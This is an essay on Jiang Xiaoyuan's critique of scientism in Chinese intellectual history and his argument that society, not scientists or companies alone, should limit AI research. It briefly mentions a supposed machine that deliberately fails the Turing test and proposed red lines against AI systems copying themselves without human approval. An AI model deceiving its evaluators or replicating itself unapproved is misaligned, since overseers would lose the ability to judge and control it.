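# Jiang Xiaoyuan's critique of scientism and his case against unrestricted AI

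## Jiang Xiaoyuan and the Chinese dispute over scientism

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where in 2017 he headed the School of History and Culture of Science. His scholarly field is the history of astronomy, and with Mu Yunqiu, a fellow historian of science, he has also written about science fiction and about the journal *Nature*. He has long argued against scientism (科学主义, also 唯科学主义), the belief that science is always correct, can solve every problem and outranks all other knowledge. From that criticism he concludes that scientists and companies should not police themselves, and that societies should stop some technologies before anyone develops them. Artificial intelligence and biotechnology are the two he considers most dangerous. (Jiang Xueqin, the YouTube lecturer known as "Professor Jiang", is someone else.)

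On 8 July 2017 Jiang put these views to two scientists before an audience of more than 300. They were Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University who had just lectured on artificial intelligence, and Lin Longnian, who studies the brain at East China Normal University. Yu Hai, a Fudan sociologist, asked most of the questions. The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily published the transcript, *人工智能* (2017), on 18 July under a headline that pitted the two humanities scholars against the two natural scientists.

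### What the word covers

Jiang did not use the word scientism in that debate. He said that people once thought science and technology were boundlessly good and perfect, but now have to reckon with danger as well. He also accepted being called a technological pessimist. His complaint is about trusting science to do good, whereas most definitions of scientism are about trusting it as a source of knowledge.

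The English word "scientism" was originally neutral. Chen Jun (2003), in *“反科学主义”对中国现代化的危害* ("The Harm of 'Anti-Scientism' to China's Modernisation"), traces it to 1877, when it meant the methods and attitudes characteristic of scientists. A later Webster's dictionary defines it as the view that the methods of natural science belong in every field of study, including philosophy and the humanities. Chen groups modern uses under three claims: every observable phenomenon falls within the scope of science, the scientific method can in principle solve any problem about such phenomena, and scientific knowledge is the highest kind and the standard for all others.

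A person can reject all three and still think highly of science. The philosopher Susan Haack, whose definition the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) adopts, describes scientism as an "over-enthusiastic and uncritically deferential attitude towards science" that overlooks its fallibility, limits and dangers. She considers scientific work uneven and sometimes corrupt, but also thinks it has made amazing progress. The word "scientism" carries an accusation, and few people apply it to themselves. Christian Baron is an exception. In *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of (Ideological) Scientism*, he argues that problems such as climate change justify some scientistic political ideologies.

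In *概论科学主义与反科学主义* ("On Scientism and Anti-Scientism"), Xiao Xianjing (2002) draws the distinction most useful for Jiang's purposes, between a narrow and a broad sense of scientism. Scientism in the narrow sense is the belief that scientific method works everywhere, including in human society, and that the knowledge it produces is more objective and rational than any other. The broad sense adds the belief that if science gives correct knowledge of nature and society, then action guided by it will succeed, and science and technology can resolve conflicts among people and between people and nature. Xiao writes that people generally use the word for both beliefs together, and pejoratively.

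Jiang mainly disputes the claim about results. That claim is close to technical optimism, the expectation that technology will on balance improve life, but a person can be a technical optimist without accepting scientism. An engineer may expect a great deal from machines and still think that law, history or ethics contain knowledge no laboratory could produce. Refuting scientism would not refute that engineer's optimism, so Jiang needs separate reasons for expecting harm.

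### How science became an authority in China

In China, the word "scientism" is tied to the history of the May Fourth movement, a wave of protest and cultural reform named after the demonstrations of 4 May 1919. Its intellectuals looked to "Mr Science" and "Mr Democracy" to rescue the country. For centuries, the Confucian classics had served as both official ideology and the framework for nearly all learning. Yang Guorong (1998), in *二十世紀初科學觀念的多重維度及其展開*, a study of what science meant to that generation, argues that when the classics lost their authority, reformers turned to science to unify knowledge instead.

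They made large claims for science. The geologist Ding Wenjiang maintained that conclusions reached without scientific method are not knowledge. Chen Duxiu, a leading figure of the movement, proposed in 1917 to replace religion with science. Hu Shi, the best-known liberal of the group, wrote that his contemporaries might no longer readily believe in an almighty God but did believe in an almighty scientific method. Yang concludes that science became a new canon, with much the same authority as the one it had displaced. Meanwhile, there was still little research, and one member of the Science Society of China worried that the promotion of science would end as idle talk.

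Some of the same men carried the idea into politics. In May 1922 Hu, Ding and others published a manifesto for "good government", calling for a constitution, open administration and planning. Yang sees a leaning towards technocracy, or rule by experts, in the manifesto, though he grants that its drafters never held the full doctrine. Technocracy is a way of distributing power, and a ministry can defer to engineers on bridges without believing that science is supreme. Scientism is only one of the reasons people give for technocracy, but in China the two have often gone together. The Diplomat (2018) offers the one-child policy as the example of scientism's growing influence in the reform era, and ChinaTalk's *Why Science Dominates China's Political Culture* traces the same way of thinking up to Xi Jinping.

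In 1923 Ding attacked the philosopher Zhang Junmai over whether science could tell people how to live, and the exchange grew into the debate on science and the philosophy of life. According to Liu Changlin's *科玄論戰* (2003), Zhang's camp held that science and reason apply only within limits to human life. Ding replied that a person who understands how the universe, living things and the mind are related will enjoy life more, and will have the skill to do good as well as the wish. Yang objects, fairly, that knowing how to do good does not settle what a person ought to do. Benjamin Elman's *“Universal Science” Versus “Chinese Science”* places the debate in the aftermath of the First World War, which had given the doubters new arguments.

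After 1949 the attacks on science came from the state. Hu Huakai (2020), in *破而不立 欲速不达*, identifies three peaks in the campaigns against "bourgeois" thinking in the natural sciences between the 1950s and the 1970s, and finds that the campaigns considerably damaged the research they were supposed to speed up. The Cultural Revolution was the worst period. According to Liu Bing, in *文革中的《自然辯證法雜誌》*, more than 300 scientific and technical journals stopped publication, the authorities sent over 300,000 researchers to rural cadre schools, and, by an official count, 229 scientific staff were hounded to death in the Chinese Academy of Sciences alone.

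This history probably explains much of the alarm that criticism of science still causes. Xu Liangying, whose essays are collected in *科学•民主•理性* (2020) ("Science, Democracy, Reason"), lost his post at the Academy as a "rightist" in 1957 and spent twenty years as a farmer. He returned to edit Einstein's writings and to campaign for science and democracy together as the unfinished work of May Fourth. Someone with that past could easily hear an attack on the authority of science as a repeat of earlier ones.

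Doubt about Mr Science became respectable only in the 1980s. Wang Hui, in *“科学主义”与社会理论的几个问题* ("'Scientism' and Some Problems of Social Theory"), attributes the change to translations, including D. W. Y. Kwok's history of scientism in modern Chinese thought, and to the influence of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who blamed central planning on the misuse of scientific method in social questions. Many readers then came to see the social authority of science as a root of despotism, contrary to the earlier view.

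Wang thinks they reversed it too neatly. He points out that science had freed people from older authorities, which nobody can explain if the social use of science is despotic by nature. In his view, whether science frees or controls people depends on the circumstances and on who uses it. He also distrusts the habit of blaming an ideology called scientism while treating "science itself" as innocent. This objection applies to many critics of scientism, but less to Jiang, who blames science as well as people's beliefs about it.

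### The charge that anti-scientism holds China back

By 2002 the argument had become a dispute about national policy. Xiao describes one party that wanted China to promote scientism because its science was still so undeveloped, and another that used the word only as a criticism. Liu Ming (2002) took the first party's side in *以科学理性澄清几对重要关系*, regretting that the country was still far from accepting science as the basic measure of the true, the good and the beautiful.

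Chen Jun made the fullest case against the critics a year later. He argued that anti-scientism (反科学主义), whose holders insist that they oppose scientism and not science, was a Western import. In his account, Husserl, Heidegger and Marcuse were responding to societies that technology had already transformed. He argued that China was not such a society and could not have too much modern science, because its Confucian tradition had left it with none.

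Chen also argues that when Chinese writers apply the imported concept of scientism to May Fourth, they condemn people merely for saying that science is valuable. His example is the founding statement of the magazine *Kexue* ("Science"), which credited science with benefits to material life, knowledge and morals. The critics labelled this scientism, but Chen reads it as an appeal for national survival by people who had correctly seen what the country lacked.

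Chen then argues that attacks on the scientific outlook do harm. He cites surveys in which 0.3 per cent of the Chinese public met the standard for scientific literacy, against 4.4 per cent in the European Community in 1989 and 6.9 per cent in the United States in 1990. He links the gap to the persistence of superstition and pseudoscience. In his view, modernisation needs a scientific outlook as much as it needs factories, and scholars who disparage that outlook while praising Confucian culture are working against modernisation. He concludes that China needs more scientism if the word just means scientific spirit, though he concedes that the doctrine of an all-powerful scientific method deserves criticism.

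Part of Chen's criticism doesn't apply to Jiang. Chen names Yang, Kwok and two other historians of ideas, Gu Xin and Duan Zhiwen, and accuses them of wanting to restore Confucianism. Jiang's complaints in 2017 were about unemployment, accidents and human survival. He also doesn't treat science as one opinion among many. In *耶穌會士與哥白尼學說在華的傳播*, on the Jesuit astronomers in China, Jiang responds to the old accusation that the missionaries held Chinese science back by withholding Copernicus's theory. He argues that they had a scientific reason for teaching Tycho Brahe's system, which was more accurate than the Copernican one at the time.

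The literacy figures are weaker evidence than they look because they measure what people know about science, and people who know little about it may still defer to it a great deal. Xiao in fact gives the opposite explanation for pseudoscience, that frauds present themselves as scientific because people revere science. Sun Qian (2013), in *“沉不下去的橡皮鸭”与科普工作者重任*, takes Chen's side after the exposure of the qigong "master" Wang Lin, one of a string of celebrity healers and gurus, and blames the lack of a habit of rational doubt. Both explanations could be true of the same victims, and neither Xiao nor Sun offers data that would distinguish between them.

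One of Chen's premises, that China had yet to apply science and technology fully, has also weakened with time. At the Wenhui debate, Wei Hui ranked Chinese research on artificial intelligence slightly behind that of the United States and well ahead of every other country's, and recalled that machines had already checked nearly a million faces a day at the 2010 Shanghai Expo. Anti-scientism may have harmed China when it was poor and short of engineers, but it is now harder to argue that it is too early for the country to discuss side effects.

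One of Chen's remarks does count against Jiang, though Chen wrote it in praise of the Western critics. He says they cared about the place of science in culture and were not trying to stop nuclear tests or bioengineering research. Jiang does want to stop some research, so he cannot offer the usual assurance that anti-scientism does not interfere with scientific research.

Xiao distinguishes radical from constructive anti-scientism, which helps to place Jiang in the dispute. Radical anti-scientists, as Xiao defines them, deny that science reaches truth, or hold that technology must lead to disaster and should halt or even go backwards, or use both arguments to promote pseudoscience. Xiao rejects all three positions and endorses the constructive version. He accepts that scientific knowledge is true within limits and that technology has helped people, but denies that progress guarantees freedom,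 equality or safety. He thinks this version is also good for science. His example is the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, who came close to relativity but then distrusted his own formulas because of his attachment to Newton.

Jiang is closer to the constructive critics Xiao describes, since he wants to block particular technologies rather than science as such. But those critics ask only that people understand harmful effects and avoid them where possible. Preventing a technology from being created is a stronger demand, and Xiao's argument does not justify it.

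The Peking University philosopher Liu Huajie (2010), a fellow critic of scientism, challenged a different defence of science. Zhang Kaixun had written that science and technology are tools with no values or responsibility of their own, so people alone answer for the consequences. In his reply, *科学不是人* ("Science Is Not a Person"), Liu began by denying that the title was an insult to science. He called Zhang's claim a commonplace that scientists and the public accepted without examination, and added that the dominance of scientism kept most people from contradicting it openly. Seven years later, Lin Longnian put much the same argument as Zhang's to Jiang on the Wenhui stage.

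## Why Jiang denies that science is automatically good

Jiang did not set out his case step by step on the Wenhui stage. His remarks there, together with his work as a historian, amount to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientific results can be wrong.
2. A correct result is not good merely because it is correct.
3. Some research carries dangers that good use cannot remove.
4. Therefore, society as well as scientists should have a say in whether to pursue a line of research.

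Few scientists would dispute that results can be wrong, or that a correct result can do harm. The disagreement is mostly about whether science can still be dangerous when it is used well.

### Good science that was wrong

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Jiang's own field. In his paper on the Jesuit astronomers, he defends their choice of Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. Astronomers abandoned that system long ago, but those who preferred it to Copernicus's around 1600 had good reasons, because Copernicus had no answer to two objections. If the Earth moved round the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly over the year, but nobody published a measurement of such a shift until Friedrich Bessel in 1838. And if the Earth turned, it seemed that a stone thrown straight up should land west of the thrower.

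Jiang then compares the systems by standards people could apply at the time, which did not include closeness to the truth because they did not yet know it. Simplicity helped Copernicus less than popular books suggest, since he still needed 34 circles to Ptolemy's 79. Jiang also denies that simplicity is a scientific standard at all, because nature may not be simple. Galileo's discovery that Venus has phases like the Moon's ruled out Ptolemy's system but fitted both Copernicus's and Tycho's. Tycho's system was much more accurate than Copernicus's, with calculated positions for Mars within 2 arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree, while tables based on Copernicus still misplaced planets by 4 or 5 degrees around 1600.

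So a theory could be the most accurate of its day and still be false. Jiang adds that Copernicus's system is also far from the real universe. He doesn't go on to say that "scientific" and "correct" mean different things, but his examples strongly suggest it.

The same history also gives people reason to trust science. Astronomers overturned Tycho's system with his own method. They built a model, predicted what the sky would look like, checked, and revised the model when it failed. Jiang admires this method and considers its introduction to China the Jesuits' greatest achievement. In eight contests between 1629 and 1643 over eclipses and the positions of planets and the Moon, Western predictions beat the traditional Chinese ones every time. Scientists' results should therefore be checked, but their fallibility is a poor reason to stop research. It gives Jiang's case fairly modest support,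 since experts who say that a technology is safe may be mistaken even if they have reasoned well, but so may Jiang when he predicts disaster.

### Correct results that do harm

Liu Huajie, the philosopher who answered Zhang Kaixun, gives the clearest examples of correct knowledge that does harm. In *科学传播的三种模型与三个阶段* (2009) ("Three Models and Three Stages of Science Communication"), he denies that all scientific knowledge is beneficial or that everyone should spread it. His examples include methods for synthesising narcotics, making atomic bombs smaller and designing computer viruses, as well as the fact that melamine, an industrial chemical, raises the reading in protein tests on milk. Suppliers used melamine to disguise watered-down milk, some of which went into the Sanlu company's infant formula, and the scandal broke in 2008.

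The suppliers understood the chemistry correctly. But inspectors need to know about melamine as much as fraudsters do, and Liu concludes only that spreading such knowledge may be reasonable under suitable social conditions. A defender of science can accept all of this and still blame the suppliers.

### The unequal sword

Chinese writers often call science and technology a double-edged sword. The metaphor suggests that the benefits come with some danger, which most people would accept while trying to be careful.

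In the Wenhui debate, Jiang argued that the two edges of the sword were becoming more and more unequal, with the harmful edge growing. Yu Hai had said that if artificial intelligence (AI) led to human extinction, it would violate the highest principle, existence. Lin Longnian replied that extinction was not certain, because either humans would destroy AI or AI would destroy humans, with a 50 per cent chance of each. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone would develop AI now.

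Lin gave no basis for his odds and may not have meant them as a forecast. Jiang's reply is still a good answer to anyone who accepts them, because extinction, unlike an ordinary side effect, would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits or repair the damage. But the exchange is not evidence that the odds are that bad, and Jiang offered no measurement of harm and benefit across science as a whole, which would have to include modern medicine. His claim is more plausible if it is about the worst that could happen, because a technology can do more good than harm in most years and still make the worst possible disaster larger.

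### The neutrality thesis

Yu then asked whether scientists should consider the consequences when a technology might break basic ethical limits, or whether they still put scientific truth above everything. Lin bluntly defended the neutrality thesis. He said that the problem of the double-edged sword will always exist, but that the harm is undoubtedly caused "by the people who use it, not by scientists". He added that fear of science does not help a nation survive.

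Seven years earlier Zhang Kaixun, then on the standing committee of the China Association for Science and Technology, had objected to the sword metaphor. In *探究科学普及的人文内涵* (2010) ("Exploring the Humanistic Content of Science Popularisation"), he argues that science is only "instrumental wisdom", so the metaphor wrongly puts the blame on science. He worries that it gives opponents of scientism an excuse to demand that humanity give up science for safer tools, and that people who have misused science will blame it for their own foolishness. He expects this mistake to lead to many others, as theorems follow from an axiom in Euclid.

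Lin excuses scientists, while Zhang excuses science itself and holds people responsible, including scientists. In the same essay, Zhang warns that economic interests are wrecking the environment, and he hopes that a clearer idea of responsibility will make people think harder about what their science may lead to. Someone could accept everything he says and still support strict limits on research.

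Lin also conceded in the debate that researchers like him kill animals to study the brain, and that this is an evil by Jiang's standard. "Indeed it is!" he said. He defended the work because the knowledge can save patients with brain disease. The concession is hard to reconcile with his own position, because the researchers do the harm themselves, before anybody has used the result. His defence is that the benefit outweighs the harm, and other people are entitled to check that judgement.

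### Liu Huajie's answer to Zhang

The most detailed reply to Zhang is Liu's, not Jiang's. Liu first objects that Zhang is inconsistent. Zhang also writes that the ultimate value of science is humanistic, and Liu argues that nobody can credit science with good values and then say it has none. This objection is not decisive, because Zhang could answer that science is valuable for its usefulness but has no moral character. Liu himself wonders whether Zhang is using "value" in more than one sense.

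Liu's argument about purposes is stronger. He argues that everyone who worked on the idea of an atomic bomb intended from the start to kill people or threaten to, and that the MP18 and the AK-47 were also designed to kill. If only users were to blame for harm, he continues, drug addiction would be the addict's own affair, yet the law restricts the production and sale of drugs and may even forbid people to grow poppies for their beauty. He adds that chemists have made the drug problem worse by finding better ways to purify drugs.

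Liu agrees with Zhang that people are responsible for the consequences. But he denies that one can cleanly separate those who produce knowledge from those who use it, and he complains that the word "people" is too vague, since it could mean politicians, scientists, capitalists or their customers. He also dislikes the sword metaphor, partly because he finds it too mild. He writes that humanity, on average, now produces knowledge faster than it can understand or control it. He compares the situation to a baby with more and more objects in front of it, from pebbles and toys to razor blades, anthrax and a nuclear button. Liu himself had held Zhang's view more than ten years earlier.

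His examples are mostly weapons and drugs, which have an obvious purpose. They are weaker evidence about discoveries made without such a purpose. The chemists who first split uranium, in 1938, were not trying to build a bomb. Liu's broader claim that all of science involves values may still be true, but it does not make those chemists responsible for Hiroshima. Jiang does not need the broader claim, because his argument requires only that some research is dangerous however well people use it.

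### A chemist with one kind of customer

Suppose a chemist works out a cheaper way to make an illegal drug that has no medical use, and only traffickers are likely to want the method. On Lin's rule, only the traffickers do harm, which is very hard to believe if the chemist knew what the method was for. Zhang's version is more plausible here, since it treats the method as innocent but holds the chemist partly responsible for choosing to develop it. Jiang can say, without blaming anyone, that the method has no good use, so careful use won't make it safe and the harm should be prevented before the method exists.

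If the same chemistry might also produce a painkiller, a ban could deprive patients of it, and somebody would have to guess in advance which use will matter more. Much research is of this kind, and so is AI, which Wei Hui had told the same audience was already used for translation and fingerprint recognition. The drug with no good use shows that Jiang's third premise is true in at least one case, but not that it is true of AI.

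The neutrality thesis does not affect the first premise, and it supports the second, because science with no moral value of its own is not automatically good. It can defeat the third premise if someone applies that premise to science in general. If a technology is dangerous only because of what people choose to do with it, better laws and better users can remove the danger, and the research can go ahead. This reply works for the painkiller, but it fails for research with no good use, and it would also fail for a machine that acted against everybody's wishes. Lin's own estimate of a 50 per cent chance that machines destroy humanity seems to involve such a machine, and it would be odd to blame the users for that outcome.

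Deciding who is to blame for a harm also does not settle what a society should allow. Governments hold bombers responsible for bombings and still restrict the sale of explosives.

### Who should decide

Jiang's conclusion also depends on a fourth premise, that people who would bear a risk should have some say in whether to take it. He did not argue for this in 2017, though few would reject it outright. Scientists usually know best what their research might produce, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk other people should accept for it.

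In the debate, Jiang described his new book, *今天让科学做什么* ("What Should We Let Science Do Today?"), which sorts science and technology into four types. One covers contested work that is unnecessary, and another covers contested work that is now unavoidable, including AI. Whether work is necessary depends on what a society wants and fears, so experiments can't settle the question. This argument supports giving the public a say, but it doesn't establish that the public should reject the work or who should represent the public.

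Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, reach a similar position without Jiang's pessimism. In *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* (2026), on what AI development can and ought to do, they write that people should not do everything that is technically possible. They want experts in technology and in ethics to assess possible directions for AI beforehand, let some continue and halt others. Regulation would then adjust as the technology developed, with regular reviews.

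Wang and Zhang Wei's reasons are mostly about everyday life. They retell the story of Cook Ding from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, in which a cook carves oxen with such skill that the work nourishes him. Engineers might build an intelligent knife that carves better, but Wang and Zhang Wei ask why anyone should want it. They object that people would have to pay for the knife, its repairs and the transport of cattle to a central slaughterhouse, and would lose work that is good for body and mind. The expense is a weak objection, since machines often get cheaper, but the work would be lost even if the knife were free.

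They also worry about children who depend on screens and about patients whose doctors can no longer talk to them. Some of these harms can arise without anyone misusing the technology or meaning harm. They build up unnoticed and may be irreversible by the time they are obvious. This gives Jiang's third premise some support without relying on the risk of extinction, although good habits and better design could presumably prevent part of the damage.

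Wang and Zhang Wei call AI a tool, as Zhang Kaixun would, but they add that companies can build their own interests into it at the design stage, where users won't see them. They disagree with Jiang about whether AI threatens human survival. In their view, people who fear that AI will one day rule humanity have turned it into a god. They argue that AI can never replace intuition and imagination, and that it imitates only some functions of the left half of the brain, which they match with the slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2. This argument is the weakest part of their paper, because Kahneman's two systems are not the two halves of the brain, and a machine would not need human intuition to be dangerous.

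## Whether scientists and companies can regulate themselves

Jiang distrusts self-regulation, in which researchers or companies set and enforce the limits on their own work, because people who gain from advancing a technology are badly placed to decide when to stop. This can be true even if they are honest and well informed. An engineer may understand a machine's dangers better than anyone and still be the wrong person to decide whether to build it, because stopping would mean giving up what she works for. Engineers may still be the right people to make a machine safer, since that usually helps them finish it.

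Scientists may gain money from their work or satisfy their curiosity. A university can forbid its researchers to own shares in companies that might profit from their work, but no similar rule could stop them from being curious. Jiang's evidence about money comes from several years of research on scientific journals, while his evidence about curiosity comes from only a few minutes on the Wenhui stage.

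### Money and the journal *Nature*

While studying the science fiction in *Nature*, Jiang and Mu Yunqiu came across an article there by Eugene Garfield, an American businessman, promoting the impact factor. This number is used to rank journals by how often other articles cite them. Jiang presented their findings in a February 2017 lecture, which Wenhui Daily printed as *我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* ("We Can't Go On Kneeling to the Impact Factor!"). Chinese institutions took the number very seriously. Ten years earlier, he said, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some universities had paid 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for a paper in *Nature*.

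Garfield's company, which he had renamed the Institute for Scientific Information in 1960, published the rankings from 1975. According to Jiang, Garfield said the name would lead people, especially in the Third World, to take the company for a state-run non-profit body. Jiang blamed Chinese scientists and administrators for treating a private company's product as a public standard. He did not blame Garfield for choosing the name, since businesses pursue profit.

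A journal's impact factor for a given year is the number of citations that year to everything it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of "citable items", mostly research papers, that it published in those two years. Only three of *Nature*'s 18 sections counted as citable items, but citations to all 18 were included.

Suppose a magazine publishes 200 papers in two years, along with many news items and essays, and receives 4,000 citations. Its impact factor is 20. If the editors had left out the 50 least-cited papers, which brought in 200 citations in total, the magazine would have had 3,800 citations and 150 papers. Publishing less research would have raised its impact factor to about 25 and moved it up the rankings.

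Jiang and Mu found that some leading journals had moved in this direction. According to the lecture, *Nature* had cut its research papers by half since 1975, and *The Lancet* had cut its papers to between a quarter and a fifth of the earlier number. After its impact factor fell in 1999, *The Lancet* complained that the company had counted too many citable items, and the company corrected the figure. The journal then reduced its research items from 821 in 2000 to 271 in 2014, and its impact factor recovered strongly. Another medical journal, apparently *PLoS Medicine*, calculated its impact factor as 11, while the company calculated it as 3. The journal and the company bargained, and the next year's figure was 8.

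Jiang concluded from this that there was reason to believe Garfield's company and *Nature* had tacitly colluded from 1975 onwards. *Nature* and *Science* had published Garfield's articles and, Jiang said, declined to print objections. When Garfield revised the formula, both journals rose in the rankings. *Nature* ranked 38th in 1974, with an impact factor of 4, and ninth in the 2016 figures, with an impact factor of 38.

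The evidence that journals responded to the formula is good, but the evidence of collusion is circumstantial, because a journal can profit from a formula without colluding with its inventor. The figures are also not entirely consistent. In an interview with the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), Jiang said *Nature* had gone from publishing about 1,000 papers a year in the 1970s to just over 800, a fall of about a fifth, not a half. He also said the journal had no anonymous peer review, yet he quoted its editor, Philip Campbell, saying that referees advised the staff, who then made the decision.

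Peter Lipsky, who edited a rheumatology journal in the *Nature* group, also complained about the bargaining. He wrote in 2007 that a for-profit company chose the citable items by "a secret formula that apparently can be influenced by negotiation". He cited *PLoS Medicine*, so his complaint and Jiang's example probably go back to the same case. *Nature*'s 2016 editorial *Time to remodel the journal impact factor* called metrics "intrinsically reductive" and potentially dangerous, and announced that the group's journals would present a wider range of indicators. This is some evidence that an institution can correct a practice that benefits it, though *Nature* took four decades to do so.

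### From journals to laboratories

The study shows that commercial rewards can change how respected scientific institutions behave. Jiang also needs evidence that laboratories carry on with work they know to be dangerous, which the study doesn't provide. Journal editors don't decide whether to build dangerous machines, and an editor who drops weak papers to improve a ranking may distort science but endangers nobody directly.

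One of Jiang's examples comes from laboratory research. In 2016 Han Chunyu, an associate professor in Hebei province, published a new method of gene editing in *Nature Biotechnology*. He became a vice-chairman of the provincial science association and received national research funding, and the province promised 200 million yuan for his research. Then teams in China and abroad failed to repeat his experiment. Han had received much of the reward before anyone could check the result, and scientists who expect the same have a reason to publish early. But the case concerns unreliable research, so it is little evidence of whether Han or anyone else would have ignored a danger.

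Many scientists also have a direct financial interest in their own discoveries. New Left Review's *Scientific Capitalism* points out that four of the six winners of one year's Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry had founded companies. A founder who stops a line of research may lose a business as well as a project. But founders often have more power to stop than employees do, and a company can lose a lot of money by selling something dangerous. That risk gives the company a reason to be careful, though a weaker one when most of the harm would fall on strangers.

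Jiang's own remedy for the journals was mild. He wanted any Chinese ranking system to be more transparent than Garfield's, and thought several systems could coexist. He recommended *Nature*'s mixture of research and popular writing to Chinese publishers as a way to earn both academic respect and money. So he thinks an institution with commercial interests can do good work, but that outsiders should be able to see how the institution operates.

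### Curiosity and the driverless car

At the Wenhui debate, Jiang cited a point from one of Wei Hui's slides, that nobody could be convicted when a driverless car caused an accident, and asked what Wei could do about such harms now that he had seen them. Wei replied that researchers still had only a shallow understanding of the harms, so they would keep pushing the technology forward. When Jiang asked whether he didn't see a problem with that, Wei acknowledged that there was "indeed a problem."

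Wei then gave an example against himself. A driverless car has to recognise traffic lights, but a camera can confuse them with other red and green objects. An engineer might instead give every junction an internet address, so that the car could use its satellite position to look up the state of the lights online. In theory this works perfectly, but anyone who hacked the site could change the signals and cause a crash. Wei said the designer would try it anyway because nobody had tried it before, and Jiang thanked him for the vivid answer.

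In his lecture the same day, which Wenhui Daily (2017) printed on 19 July, Wei had listed four social risks of AI: unequal ownership of the technology, unemployment, loss of privacy, and loss of control over machines such as drones and driverless cars, including through hacking. He said that while a risk was small or still controllable, researchers thought more about whether something was technically challenging or feasible. He did not give money as a reason for continuing.

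Wei's answer has a reasonable defence. If engineers don't understand a harm, more research may be the only way to understand it, and nobody can learn how a driverless car fails without building one and testing it. But his example doesn't fit this defence very well, because he could describe the attack before anyone had built the system. He might have learned how to prevent it through more research, but the reason he gave for going ahead was that the idea was new.

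Lin Longnian expressed a broader version of the same attitude. When a reporter asked why he expected science to do more good than harm, he answered that humanity had survived its weapons of mass destruction so far and could not fully control where evolution was going. He said people needed to make the most of the present and explore the mysteries of science in the time they had. These are weak reasons to expect more good than harm. Two scientists on one afternoon are a small sample, and others might have answered Jiang more cautiously. But neither man was careless or opposed to regulation, and Wei went on to suggest a law.

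### Wei's line at consciousness

After Yu Hai mentioned the ethical limits on cloning, Wei called the legislation on cloning a good model and asked whether AI needed similar laws. He said that researchers who imitate the brain move from calculation to reasoning and then to memory, and may have to hold back when they reach human consciousness. He illustrated the limit with two films, *I, Robot*, in which a company wants to destroy a robot that has become self-aware and can dream, and *A.I.*, in which a robot child outlives the parents he loves.

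Wei, a working AI scientist, proposed unprompted that the law should stop part of his own field. This is evidence that scientists can see the need for limits. It also supports Jiang in one respect, since Wei wanted a law rather than reliance on his colleagues' good judgement. Lin immediately disagreed. He expected conscious robots to become a major direction of research, with every country investing heavily in them.

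Consciousness is a poor basis for a legal limit, though. Wei told the audience later that science might not yet have the methods to explain how consciousness arises, and an inspector could hardly enforce the limit if nobody knows how to detect consciousness. Jiang added that a machine with bad intentions might deliberately fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Wei's law would also do nothing about the driverless car, which can hit someone without being conscious.

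Nine years later, remarks by Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, showed how hard it would be to tell whether anyone had crossed the line. In 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), an interview with journalists, he said AI was not yet conscious in the narrow human sense but already behaved in ways that resembled consciousness. Wei's law would permit research to continue on the first judgement but might forbid it on the second. Huang also called self-improving AI "feasible but uncontrollable", though he opposed excessive talk of danger.

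Other scientists have looked for limits that are easier to test. ChinaTalk reports that prominent Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing in March 2024 and drafted a consensus statement on red lines for AI behaviour, such as a system copying itself without human approval. But the statement is not binding. Tsinghua CISS (2025), a security research centre in Beijing, published a commentary complaining that experts sign declarations at one conference after another, but the world returns to fierce competition as soon as the panels end.

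### What Anthropic did in 2026

Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already listed the failure of corporate self-governance as one reason existing controls would not contain the risks of AI. The 2026 record of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, is more mixed.

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University recounts in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that early in the year Anthropic refused to let the US government use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government then told agencies to phase out the company's products. Anthropic kept its limit and lost a powerful customer as a result, which would be unexpected if companies always put money first.

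In February, however, Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This may be true, and it isn't simply an excuse for making money, but it also supports a good deal of Jiang's case. If competition makes it unwise for even a willing company to stop alone, the decision to stop has to come from outside the company.

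### Outside control and its own interests

One form of outside control is an audit, in which an independent firm checks a company's safety work. Jiang's study of journals is more useful here than it was for laboratories, because Garfield's company was also an outside assessor. It bargained with the journals it assessed over a calculation it would not fully disclose. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI company could come under similar pressure. Publishing the auditor's methods would help, as would having someone other than the company choose the auditor. Even then, an audit can establish whether a company follows its safety rules without settling whether it should be building the system.

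In China the state does some of the checking itself. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023, require providers of public-facing services that could sway opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules control what reaches users but leave most laboratory research alone, whereas Jiang wants the technology stopped at the source.

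A broader law may follow. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, says that China has committed to studying AI legislation and will move on to drafting it. The essay warns against early, strict and general regulation because such regulation treats very different systems and stages of development as one thing. This is a fair objection to a law against AI as a whole, but a weaker one to a ban on a specific kind of research.

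If scientists should not decide alone, others must share the decision or have authority over them. The editors who introduced Wu Guosheng's *当代中国的科学传播* (2016) ("Science Communication in Contemporary China") wrote that society as a whole must assess what becomes of research results, but society as a whole can't do this directly. In *转基因安全应该谁说了算* (2015) ("Who Should Have the Final Say on GM Safety?"), the Peking University philosopher Zhu Xiaomin offers a more definite scheme. Responding to an agriculture official who had said that professional bodies, and not "Auntie Wang next door", should judge the safety of genetically modified food, Zhu argues that experts have authority over the technical question, the public has a say in government policy, and consumers decide what to eat. The scheme applies only in part to AI, because consumers can refuse genetically modified food but can't opt out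 of a machine that endangers everyone.

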